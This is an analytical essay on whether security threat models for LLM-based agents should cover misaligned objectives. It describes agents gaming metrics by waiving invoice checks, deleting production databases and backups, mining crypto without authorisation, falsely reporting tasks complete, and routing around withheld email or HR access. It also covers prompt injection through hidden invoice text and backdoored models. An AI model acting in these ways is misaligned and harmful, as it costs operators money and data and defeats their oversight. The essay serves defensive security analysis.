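# Does alignment belong in the security threat model of an LLM-based agent?

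## What is a threat model, and what does it mean for an agent to be misaligned?

An LLM-based agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that underlies chatbots, joined to software that lets it use tools and change things outside itself, such as by sending mail, editing a file or paying a bill. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards institute, describes such systems in nearly the same terms and adds that they may run with little or no human oversight. An agent's operator is whoever deploys it and gives it permissions. The agent's authorised purpose is everything the operator intends for it, written and unwritten. Part of that purpose usually goes unwritten, because nobody writes down every limit that a sensible employee would take for granted.

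A threat model is a structured account of what security engineers want to protect, what could harm it, by what route, and what they will do about it. It can be a diagram, a page of prose or a table. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The second question covers both the harm and its route, and the last checks the threat model itself. The wording is deliberately loose. Shostack (2024), one of the fifteen, explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that technical staff can get stuck on what counts as a "threat", and that asking what can go wrong produces more answers and less argument about terms.

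### The invoice agent

A company might use an agent to check the invoices it receives. The agent can read the company's mail and contracts. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, then approves payment or passes the invoice to a person. It can also waive a check, since a rule that held up every invoice with a missing receipt would leave honest suppliers unpaid.

The company is imaginary, but agents of this kind are a common example in the field. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) presents a training game in which security staff practise attacks on a simulated platform whose agents take on new suppliers, look for fraud and process invoices. (OWASP is a volunteer community best known for its ranked lists of software risks.) Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* opens with an agent that reimburses employees' expenses. In May, the US cyber security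 agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with ASD's ACSC (its Australian counterpart) and four other agencies. One of its scenarios involves an agent that handles procurement approvals and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. All of these are teaching scenarios, not records of real thefts.

The company wants to protect its money, but information security traditionally focuses on protecting three properties of information, which US federal law defines in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised restrictions on who may see information; the agent would breach it by mailing one supplier's contract prices to a rival. Integrity means guarding against improper changes to information or its destruction. It fails if the company's books come to show a $45,000 debt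 that the company does not owe, and the company loses money as a result. Availability means timely and reliable access to information; the agent would damage it by flooding the payment system with repeated queries until the staff could not pay anyone.

The definition of integrity uses the word "improper", and an approval can be improper even when the agent had every permission it needed to make it. The same statute's general definition of information security uses the word "unauthorized". It is harder to say whether such an approval is also unauthorized, and much of the disagreement in later sections stems from that question.

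### A conventional threat model

Four threats would appear in almost any threat model for this agent.

Prompt injection redirects an agent through instructions hidden in material it reads. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for defending agents while they run, describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice, causing the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The transfer goes through because there are too many invoices for employees to verify each one by hand.

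A poisoned model is one whose training data somebody has corrupted to bias its later decisions. NIST also lists the closely related backdoor, which somebody deliberately places in a model.

An attacker can impersonate the agent without tricking the model, by stealing the secret key or token that the agent uses to prove its identity to the payment system. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that theft is easiest when the operator never changes the keys, shares them among several agents or protects them badly.

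In the same agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the audit log records these actions as the trusted agent's.

| What could go wrong | Route | What it harms | What the operator does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in an invoice | Integrity of payment details | Mark invoice text as untrusted; have a person confirm new bank details |
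| Poisoned model | Corrupted training data or a planted backdoor | Integrity of the agent's decisions | Use models from trusted sources; test them before granting access |
| Stolen credentials | A copied key or token | Confidentiality of mail and contracts; integrity of payments | Give each agent its own keys; change them often |
| Compromised tool | A minor component with too much access | Integrity of contracts and payments | Allow only vetted tools; cut each permission to the minimum |

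The last column lists only measures that reduce a risk. Shostack notes that an organisation can also eliminate a risk, accept it or transfer it. The company could take away the agent's power to waive checks, accept occasional losses on bills under $100, or buy insurance against fraud.

The table agrees reasonably well with the field's publications. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a list of the top ten risks for agents in December 2025. The risks summarized in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* include goal hijacking through malicious content, abuse of identity and privilege, and weaknesses in the supply chain of tools and other components.

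Every row of the table also involves an attacker, someone who wrote the hidden text, corrupted the data, copied the key or broke into the tool. Security people mostly think this way, and some definitions assume an attacker. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft guide for NIST, describe an exercise that models "the attack and defense sides" for selected data. Other definitions are wider. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* covers any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and its entry for *threat source* includes situations that may trigger a weakness by accident. The Manifesto warns practitioners against paying exaggerated attention to adversaries. So a problem without an attacker can still belong in a threat model, though it would be an unusual entry.

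### Four reasons for one bad approval

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing an agent's failures to their source, works through a case in which a user asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice from Acme Consulting for a data migration project. Suppose, in a variation on this case, that Acme never did the work and the agent approves payment anyway. The software has not crashed and the agent has stayed within its permissions, so why did it approve the payment?

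An attacker may have taken control of the agent, which we call a hijack. The attacker could have put a line in white type on the bill telling the agent to treat the work as delivered, or used one of the other routes in the table.

The agent may instead have made a random error. Language models get things wrong fairly often. One reason, according to ASD's ACSC and its partners, is that developers typically train them to produce text that resembles what people rate highly, not to notice when a question lies beyond their knowledge. A model that finds no delivery record may invent a plausible one. An error like this serves no goal and favours nobody, and the same agent might reject a valid bill on another day.

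A third explanation is that the agent misread an ambiguous instruction. The finance manager wrote "clear the routine invoices before the quarter ends". She wanted the agent to deal with them, but it took "clear" to mean "approve". The agencies' guidance calls misreading human intent a common risk when people define a task poorly.

The remaining possibility is that the approval served a misaligned objective, which here means a goal that the agent's behaviour serves and that differs from its authorised purpose. For the invoice agent, that goal is likely to be closing invoices fast. It could arise without anybody intending it. Suppose the operator counts invoices closed per day, tries several versions of the agent's instructions, and keeps whichever scores best. Most invoices stay open because the agent is waiting for a delivery record, so a version that waives that check more freely will score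 better, and the operator will keep it. The agent's choices need only lean consistently towards speed and away from paying what the company owes; the agent doesn't need to have desires or know that it is doing wrong.

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal or measure while defeating its point. The agencies' example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. The invoice agent that waives checks to close bills is another example. In both cases the model may be uncompromised, meaning that no attacker has poisoned, backdoored or hijacked it.

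CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, initially defines misalignment much more broadly, as any behaviour that diverges from what a system's developers or users intended. That would include the random error and the misreading too. The primer then distinguishes between ordinary errors; strategic misalignment, in which a model exploits a loophole, conceals something or breaks one instruction to satisfy another; and lasting goals hostile to human control. The speed-seeking invoice agent belongs with the loophole cases, so worrying about it doesn't require believing that machines are hostile.

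The distinction between a misreading and a misaligned objective is the least clear of all, and the agencies put both under one heading. If the manager did ask for speed, the agent may have misunderstood her or may be gaming her request. A practical test is to correct the instruction by telling the agent that "clear" means "decide on". This should fix a misreading. If the behaviour serves speed, however, the agent may stop waiving the delivery check but start accepting flimsy proof of delivery.

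### Why one approval does not show the cause

In all four cases, the payment system records a valid approval from an agent authorized to give it. Running the case again may not show which one occurred, since an agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical, partly because the model's output involves chance and partly because the agent's surroundings have changed in the meantime. If the second run rejects the Acme bill, that would be expected after a random error, but it could also happen with an agent that favors speed only most of the time.

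Several agents may also share the work, which can make an action hard to trace. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of wrongly approved payments in a system in which one agent plans, another retrieves documents, and a third executes. Each agent keeps only a partial log, so nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the error.

In *TRACE*, the problem arises even further from the decision. The agent looks up the company's payment procedure, last updated in January 2024, and reads that invoices under $50,000 need four checks: that the supplier is on the approved list, that order, receipt and invoice match, that a contract is active, and that the budget has room. It correctly notes that $45,000 is under $50,000. *TRACE* locates the root cause in that lookup, a step where the agent could see no problem. The agent faithfully followed a faulty document, which is a fifth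 explanation and shows that the four reasons here are not exhaustive.

A pattern over many approvals can separate the causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bad invoice in ten needs a slow check, which means waiting for a reply from another department. If an agent errs at random, about one in ten of its bad approvals would be a slow-check invoice. If its behaviour serves speed, most of them would be. A single bad approval of a slow-check invoice therefore raises the odds of a misaligned objective over random error by a factor of up to ten. But if random error was a hundred times as likely to begin with, it is still at least ten times as likely after that approval. Even many cases may not settle the question, because a misread instruction about slow checks would produce the same pattern, and the agent's habits may drift over the months it takes to collect the cases.

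### Two senses of "alignment"

From here on, alignment means that an agent's actions match its authorised purpose. The invoice agent is aligned if it pays what the company owes and respects the limits its operator intended, including unwritten ones. For example, permission to waive a check does not allow the agent to waive it whenever that would be quicker.

Many writers also use "alignment" to mean agreement with ethical values. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) rank agents by autonomy and describe those at the highest level as having "alignment with human values". They also write about aligning behaviour with human intentions and societal norms as if the two were the same.

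An agent can be misaligned with its authorised purpose without being misaligned in the ethical sense, and vice versa. Suppose the company tells its agent to pay small suppliers on the last day the contract allows, however badly they need the cash. An agent that does so is aligned with its authorised purpose, though plenty of people would call the practice shabby. An agent that quietly paid those suppliers early, out of something like kindness, would be misaligned in the sense used here. The argument for keeping ethics and security apart arises mainly from the ethical sense.

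Under the narrower sense of misalignment, the practical question is whether a misaligned objective should have its own row in the threat model's table, next to prompt injection and stolen credentials. Hijacks already have rows, while random errors usually go to whoever tests the software and misread instructions go back to whoever wrote them. NIST at least treats a misaligned objective as a candidate, since one of the three groups of risk in its request for information is uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the invoice agent, the new row would list the pursuit of speed as what goes wrong, the agent's ordinary permissions as the route, and the integrity of the company's payments as what suffers. The operator's response is much harder to fill in, because the agent needs those same permissions to do its job.

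## What makes an agent's failure quiet, and why does that matter for security?

The speed-seeking invoice agent could cost its company money for a year before anyone noticed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it approves 2,000 invoices a month and waives the delivery record on 60 of them. Three of those 60 are for goods that never arrived, at an average of $800 each, so the company loses $2,400 a month, or $28,800 over the year. The agent has the power to grant all 60 waivers, and honest suppliers need most of them. The payment software reports no error because it is working correctly. The loss appears only when someone compares the year's payments with what the warehouse received.

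This is a quiet failure, a harmful course of action with four marks:

- The agent has permission for every step.
- Each step, seen alone, looks like normal work.
- No alarm goes off and no software reports an error.
- The harm shows only in the total, or much later.

A step is permitted here if the access controls allow it and no explicit instruction forbids it. Unwritten limits don't count, since many of these failures do harm by breaking them. The marks are also matters of degree, and the last two depend on what the operator already checks. If the company reconciled its payments with the warehouse every Friday, the same agent's failure would be much less quiet.

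### Loud failures

The usual example of a loud failure is a deleted production database, the live one that a company's customers depend on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 incidents and demonstrated weaknesses, records that a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted one in July 2025. It did so despite repeated instructions and during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. So the agent had working credentials but not permission in the sense above. The deletion may still have looked routine. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds reported incidents offline, reconstructs this one as an agent running software tests that happened to share the live database. But a missing database is hard to overlook, because the software that needs it typically stops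 working.

*AI Agents and Data Loss* (2026), an article by the backup vendor Storware, describes a similar case from April 2026. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups attached to it in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms.

A failure isn't quiet if it does harm fast enough, even when every step is permitted. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, describes how a botched software update in 2012 set old code running at the trading firm Knight Capital. Every trade was valid and authorised, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

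Misaligned agents aren't always quiet, either. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned* adds that a routine security alert about odd network traffic led to the discovery. The researchers at first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in.

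An agent's own reports can make a failure even quieter. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks probing a group of agents that had email accounts and access to their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Such reports are worse than having no alarm, because they assure an operator who relies on them that the task succeeded.

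### Mail, calendars and salaries

Three small examples have shaped much of this discussion. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, used them in its March comment on NIST's request for information to argue that NIST's existing documents have no category for a harm in which "nothing malfunctioned".

In one example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user wanted to delete only the messages that met both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. If 600 messages arrived last month, 300 came from that person over the years, and 40 belong to both groups, the user wanted to delete 40 messages, but the agent deletes 600 + 300 − 40 = 860.

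The agent had permission to delete mail, deleting mail is normal work, and no error appears. But most people would notice an empty inbox within the day, though the loss of a six-year-old message might go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The agent misunderstood the request, which is forgivable because its reading is arguably the more natural one. It wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. If the user had written "emails from her that arrived last month", it would presumably have deleted the right 40.

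In another example, an agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation. The user granted calendar access and edited invitations are common, so no alarm goes off. The message might be harmless, or it might make a commitment to a supplier that the company discovers when the bill arrives.

Whether this agent is misaligned depends on why it had no email access. If nobody had set it up, the workaround is resourceful, or at worst a misunderstanding. If the operator withheld email so that the agent couldn't contact people, the workaround is specification gaming. Anthropic similarly observes that the difference often depends on context the agent cannot see. Correcting the instruction also helps distinguish a misunderstanding from specification gaming. If the operator forbids all contact and the agent then sends its next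 message as a comment in a shared document, it had not simply misunderstood.

Workarounds like this also occur outside thought experiments. *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for enforcing rules on agents, cites a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" result during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

Anthropic's remaining example is the quietest of the three. An operator bars an agent from the human resources system, and the agent works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. For example, if the budget gives $310,000 for the salaries of a design team of three, and two offer letters show $95,000 and $105,000, the third designer earns $110,000. The agent was allowed to read every document, and reading documents is most of what such an agent does. No single file contains the third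 salary, so the harm comes only from combining them. The designer may never find out that a colleague learned her salary this way.

This case is closer to misalignment than the calendar relay because the operator has put up a barrier whose purpose is fairly obvious. But an agent might produce the figure as a by-product of an innocent request to estimate next year's costs, without anything having steered it around the barrier. Anthropic's description of the example isn't enough to tell whether it is misalignment.

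### The agent that deletes backups

The last entry in the OWASP list of ten risks for agents is Rogue Agents (ASI10). *OWASP ASI10*, an explanation of the entry by the vendor PointGuard AI, describes a scenario in which an agent set to minimise costs deletes production backups because this is the most effective way to save money. Aikido, another security vendor, lists the same scenario alongside approval agents that silently approve unsafe actions, a case similar to the invoice agent.

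A cost-cutting agent needs permission to delete stored data, and deleting old data is its normal work. If it deletes the company's backups, the software runs as well as before, and the storage bill, the only number anyone is watching, falls. The harm comes when the main database fails and there is nothing to restore. If the company has a 1% chance of needing a backup in any given month, it has about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of going a whole year without needing one.

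If the PocketOS agent had deleted only the backups, the company might have operated for years without noticing. A company that practises restoring its data every month would find out within weeks, so how quiet this failure is depends on the operator's habits, as in the invoice case.

The backup agent is misaligned because it acts to lower spending, whereas the operator wanted to lower spending only on things the company doesn't need. Explicitly ordering it to keep backups would probably just lead it to cut something else the company needs. *OWASP ASI10 Explained*, by the software auditing firm Zealynx, gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce cloud spending and shuts down the monitoring systems.

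| Case | Permission for each step | Looks like normal work | Silent | Harm in the total or late | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | No | Partly | No | No | Overlooked hazard |
| Deleted mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Misunderstood |
| Calendar message | Yes, unless the operator had forbidden contact | Yes | Yes | Depends on the message | Either |
| Inferred salaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably misaligned |
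| Deleted backups | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone monitors backups | Yes | Misaligned |

In OWASP's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe the Rogue Agents entry as covering misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and they give Replit as an example. If the concern is agents that appear legitimate, Replit is a poor example because the incident was widely publicized.

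### The argument from quiet failures

The case for an explicit entry in the threat model can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A threat model decides what an organisation logs, what it tests and who answers for each risk.
2. People notice loud failures whether or not the threat model lists them.
3. People rarely notice quiet failures unless someone has arranged to look.
4. So an explicit entry is worth most for quiet failures.

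The premise about what a threat model decides is roughly true. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents that all begin with an attacker. Their catalogue includes 92 failures in which no attacker supplied the trigger. InjecAgent's designers set out to test prompt injection, so they aren't at fault for this gap, but a company that tested its invoice agent only for prompt injection would learn nothing about the waivers.

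Audits can have the same blind spot. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for detecting a hijacked goal, but the rule applies only if the auditor can trace the changed goal to untrusted input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent. It would not cover an agent whose operator had selected it for speed. "Decides" is a little strong, though, because law and habit also settle some of these matters. The company would keep payment records for its accountants even without a threat model.

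The premise about loud failures is also true, but its support is limited because noticing a failure doesn't necessarily undo the damage. PocketOS noticed its loss immediately and had still lost its data, apart from a three-month-old backup mentioned in Freedom of the Press Foundation's advice to newsrooms. Even after this loud failure, the foundation recommends that agents "need to be part of your threat model, too". A threat model can prevent failures as well as help people notice them, and preventing this one would have saved PocketOS's data.

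Companies already have reasons to adopt the controls that prevent loud failures. Because of thieves and careless employees, they keep test software away from live databases, ask for confirmation before a deletion and store backups separately. Adding a row about misaligned objectives to the threat model would add little protection against loud failures. But none of those controls affects an agent that approves invoices it has the power to approve. Companies also tend to fix a loud failure after it first happens, whereas the waivers cost another $2,400 every month. So the conclusion holds in a weaker form, which is that an explicit entry for misalignment adds most to what the company would have done anyway when the failures are quiet.

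Anthropic's comment offers some support for the premise about noticing, in a passage on agents that keep a memory between tasks. Such an agent may save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on. The invoice agent might note in March that Acme always delivers, then waive Acme's checks in September because of that note. By then, Anthropic writes, the defences "were watching at the wrong moment". They had cleared the incoming documents months earlier, and the waiver looks like ordinary reasoning from trusted information.

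### Would the entry lead to any control?

A sceptical engineer might object that a row for something nobody can detect will have an empty last column. This happened in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Jha et al., 2026), which matches risks from the OWASP list with controls for coding agents and lists "None" for Rogue Agents. Jha et al. explain that the risk requires an agent to operate undetected across an environment for a long time, which they consider inapplicable to a coding agent on a single system.

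However, Jha et al. set the risk aside as out of scope, so their paper does not show that controls are unavailable. A failure that is invisible in each step can also be visible in the agent's output as a whole. Snyk's lesson describes an invented agent, Indexer, which maintains a company's internal search engine and begins to rank documents by how often people open them. Security advisories, which few people open, drop out of the results. Investigators later find no exploit, malicious code or policy breach. In Snyk's story a planted document starts the trouble, so Indexer was attacked, but a badly chosen measure of relevance could have the same effect. Snyk recommends checking the output as a whole: whether the mix of documents in the results shifts over time, whether searches still find the security policies, and what a sample of the low-ranked documents contains.

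The company can check the invoice agent in a similar way, and here the entry helps by showing where to look. Over the year the agent approves 24,000 invoices, of which 720 have waivers, and 36 of those waivers are bad. If an auditor draws 50 approvals at random from all 24,000, the chance of catching at least one bad waiver is about 7%. If she draws the 50 from the waivers, the chance is over 90%. Both checks take the same amount of work, but the second requires somebody to have written down that the agent may favour speed.

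Other controls limit the damage whatever the cause. Anthropic recommends asking how much harm a compromised agent could do and restricting each tool accordingly. For example, an agent that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients. In the salary case, the company could move the offer letters out of shared storage. The objection still has some force when the agent needs the same permissions that allow the harm. A cap on payments, for instance, wouldn't help much against 36 invoices of $800.

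### Could anyone show that a quiet failure is not happening?

Another objection is that any harm can be called "quiet". If an audit finds nothing, someone who believes in quiet failures can reply that this is just what one would look like. Catalogues of incidents can't resolve this because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show how many incidents went undetected.

The objection holds against the general claim that agents are surely doing quiet damage somewhere, and nobody should put that claim in a threat model. But a more specific claim can be tested. For example, if the claim is that the agent waives delivery records to close invoices faster, waivers should cluster on the invoices with slow checks, and the claim is wrong if they don't.

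Wang and colleagues test claims of this sort by rebuilding each incident twice, once with the supposed cause and once without it, and running agents on both versions. In the Replit rebuild, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. In the control version, where the tests used a temporary database, all 15 sessions kept their data. Claims about agents can also prove false earlier, when reports are checked against their most detailed sources. Wang and colleagues found a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error.

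For the invoice agent, the two versions could differ only in how long the other department takes to reply. If the agent waives the delivery record just as often when the reply is instant, the wait isn't the reason. Finding no harm would not prove the agent safe, but it would put an upper bound on the rate of harm. By the calculation Wang and colleagues use, 30 sessions without harm are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, and more such sessions would lower that bound.

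### Isn't this just quality assurance?

Companies already test whether software does its job, and an agent that pays for undelivered goods is doing its job badly. Zealynx, which wants security teams to take the Rogue Agents entry seriously, concedes that the root cause often looks like "bad product behavior". On this view, the invoice agent needs better testing, and its failure doesn't belong in a threat model.

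The objection is right about misunderstandings. The deleted mail is a problem for whoever designs the agent's instructions and confirmation prompts, and a security team would have little to add.

Quality assurance is weaker against misaligned objectives because it compares a product with its written requirements and measures of success, and specification gaming satisfies exactly those. A team that counts closed invoices will see an agent that closes more per day as an improvement, and a one-third drop in storage costs will look like an improvement too. Someone has to check how the agent achieved these results, preferably someone whose own performance doesn't depend on them. Zealynx claims, without giving figures, that most teams test whether an agent obeys a planted instruction, but far fewer test whether it invents a shortcut when left alone under pressure to meet a metric.

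Security teams and internal auditors both have that kind of suspicion. If a company's auditors already sample the agent's waivers, a new row in the threat model would do little more than record who does the sampling. Many companies have no such check on their agents, because the engineers assume that finance is watching the payments and finance assumes that the engineers tested the agent. A threat model that names an owner at least reveals that gap, whichever department the owner belongs to.

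## Do security frameworks already cover an agent that nobody has attacked?

Companies usually write a threat model by adapting a published guide or list, so they can easily miss a risk that it omits. The older US guides apply only loosely, at best, to an agent that does harm without having been attacked. Several publications since December 2025 explicitly name this problem, though they define its scope differently.

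### Three classes of risk

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, published its request for information on agent security on 8 January 2026. It set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flawed login checks, and asked about risks that come from the machine-learning model inside the agent. NIST sorted these into three classes:

- attacks through data, such as prompt injection and poisoning;
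- models in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor;
- uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance through specification gaming or the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

The invoice agent that waives delivery records to work faster belongs in the last class, because its approvals put false debts into the company's books. When NIST announced the request, it described this class as models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". So a US standards body has explicitly treated misaligned objectives as a security issue.

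But it did so in a call for evidence, which makes no recommendations. The class also excludes some misaligned agents. Suppose the invoice agent paid every correct bill thirty days early to close it sooner. The company would lose interest on its money, but its books would be accurate, its secrets safe and its systems running. The agent would have the same misaligned objective as before, but it would fall outside the class because none of the three properties would suffer.

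CAISI also asked little about the class it had named. None of the request's 24 lettered questions mentions specification gaming or misaligned objectives, while one gives robustness to prompt injection as an example of a control. The closest is about how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, whatever their cause. A commenter could answer every question without noticing that they had left out agents that nobody has attacked.

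### Anthropic's claim of a gap

Anthropic's comment, the source of the mail, calendar and salary examples, reviews five NIST documents and contends that NIST's guidance on securing AI rests on two threat models, one in which an outsider attacks the system and one in which a person deliberately misuses it. It says neither covers an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm.

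| NIST document | Subject | Why the unattacked agent is missing, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 (March 2025) | Attacks on machine learning | It excludes failures that come from design flaws |
| AI 800-1 (draft, January 2025) | Deliberate misuse of models | A footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety |
| AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Risks of generative AI | The final version lacks the draft's wording on misalignment |
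| SP 800-218A (July 2024) | Secure development of AI models | It excludes deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61, Revision 3 (April 2025) | Responding to incidents | All seven sample incidents begin with an attacker |

The limited scope of AI 100-2 and AI 800-1 is weak evidence by itself that security frameworks have overlooked other risks. As their titles indicate, AI 100-2 is about adversarial machine learning and AI 800-1 is about misuse, and a document on one risk can leave out others without implying that they have been forgotten. Anthropic grants that each of these choices was reasonable but objects to their combined effect.

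The April 2024 draft of NIST's AI 600-1 mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in a category called "Human-AI Configuration". The final version, published three months later, dropped both and kept only risks in how people relate to AI systems, such as over-reliance and emotional entanglement. Because the list covered risks in general, the deletion doesn't show that NIST had ever counted misalignment as a security risk. Anthropic doesn't explain why NIST removed the wording.

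### Can an authorised agent cause an "incident"?

SP 800-61 is the most important of the five for this question because it is NIST's general guide to incident response, a subject that isn't limited to attacks. If an event doesn't meet the guide's definition of a cybersecurity incident, a company that follows the guide has no obvious reason to call in its response team.

The definition, which comes from federal statute, covers an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". Anthropic says that an agent acting against its operator's wishes arguably has lawful authority, for example when a user has granted it access to a calendar and it uses that access. It adds that the harm often comes from what the agent does in the world rather than from what happens to data. Microsoft also told NIST that the definition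 does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

The argument about authority is weaker than it first appears, because the invoice agent may have authority only for waivers that get honest suppliers their money, not for every waiver. The same question would arise if a clerk with the same power waived checks to go home early, and "the system let me" would be a poor defence. The phrase allows either reading, so a clearer one would be better, but the current one doesn't exclude the agent.

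Anthropic's passage leaves out the second half of the definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance issued in October, quotes it in full. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". This half requires neither harm to the three properties nor a lack of authority. If the company's acceptable-use policy for agents forbids any waiver without proof of dispatch, a waiver without proof is an incident, even if the access controls allow it. If a policy bars agents from deriving personnel data, it is also an incident when an agent works out a colleague's salary.

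An operator can therefore bring much of this behaviour within the existing definition by writing down the agent's limits. But quiet failures do most of their harm by breaking limits that nobody wrote down. Even a written rule, such as one in the finance department's handbook, might not count as a security policy. The company would have to decide whether it does before the agent breaks it, so somebody must already have thought of that possibility.

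### Threats without an adversary

Teams use incident guidance after something has gone wrong, but they build a threat model beforehand. SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment, is therefore the better comparison, though Anthropic's passage does not discuss it. Practitioners generally understand the guide to list accidental and structural threat sources as well as adversarial ones, which would agree with the NIST glossary's entry for "threat source".

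If so, Anthropic goes too far in calling the missing category a consistent pattern "across the NIST corpus". Its opening claim still holds, because it covers only NIST's frameworks for securing AI systems.

A framework can cover threats that have no adversary and still lack a category that fits the invoice agent well. A clerk who mistypes an amount is an accidental source, and a worn-out disk that corrupts the ledger is a structural one. The agent's software works properly, and nobody made a slip like the clerk's. The operator chose to count closed invoices, and the agent closes them. An assessor could still file the agent as accidental or structural, but those labels suggest remedies such as staff training and spare equipment, which wouldn't stop the waivers.

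In its request, NIST also referred commenters to SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, and cited least privilege as a practice that organisations already apply to agents. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. It gives an operator some protection from a misaligned agent, even if the operator has not identified misalignment as a risk. It does not protect against an agent like the invoice agent, which needs the access it misuses.

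### What the commenters worried about

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5, May 2026), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues describe wide agreement among the commenters that agents present novel security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

Wallsten and Oh Lam count over 80 substantive comments and call indirect prompt injection, such as text hidden in an invoice, "the consensus #1 threat". They devote one of their ten main findings to it. They mention the authorised agent that does harm in a parenthesis in the tenth finding, which collects requests for shared resources such as benchmarks and a database of weaknesses.

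This ranking is the judgement of two readers, who don't report how many filings put which threat first. A low rank doesn't mean that commenters thought the risk unreal. The way CAISI framed its questions probably influenced the ranking, and alarming figures for prompt injection may have too. The review mentions two filings that cite adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face, getting past defences more than 90% of the time. It reports no comparable figure for misaligned objectives.

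The worry also appears under other names. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. This could happen without an attacker, but the review lists it under human oversight. The review lists Ericsson's description of agents as "new insiders" under identity. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, treats reliability in high-stakes work as a separate need from resilience to prompt injection. The filing from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, links to research on models that resist being shut down.

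In its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), The Box Commons, a small organisation, calls NIST's security framing "dangerously incomplete". It argues that an agent can be technically secure and still cause what it calls "catastrophic" harm through behaviour that no infrastructure control would prevent. It wants NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a distinct security domain. The Box Commons builds credentialing systems for agents, so it stands to gain from such a domain, but its central observation is the same as Anthropic's.

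The commenters agreed more about what NIST should do next. The most common position in the review, held by Amazon and Microsoft among others, is that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. It would do this with overlays, which adapt a general catalogue to one technology. An overlay could include an entry for an agent that nobody has attacked, though such an entry may never be added.

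Several filers also argued that at least one fixed rule outside the model should determine what an agent may do, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's refusal. They had prompt injection in mind, but such a rule would equally restrain a misaligned agent if the limit can be stated in advance. For example, "never pay an unlisted account" works against both a thief and an agent rushing to finish its task. It is much harder to write a rule that lets an agent waive the delivery record only when that is sensible.

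### Is a rogue agent a compromised one?

Security teams outside government are more likely to start from the OWASP list. Explanations of its Rogue Agents entry (ASI10) differ on what makes an agent go rogue. Snyk's example, the Indexer, is a compromised agent. PointGuard AI and Aikido describe an agent that deletes backups to cut costs, without anyone having attacked it. Jha et al. focus on how long an agent operates undetected, which could happen whether or not it was attacked.

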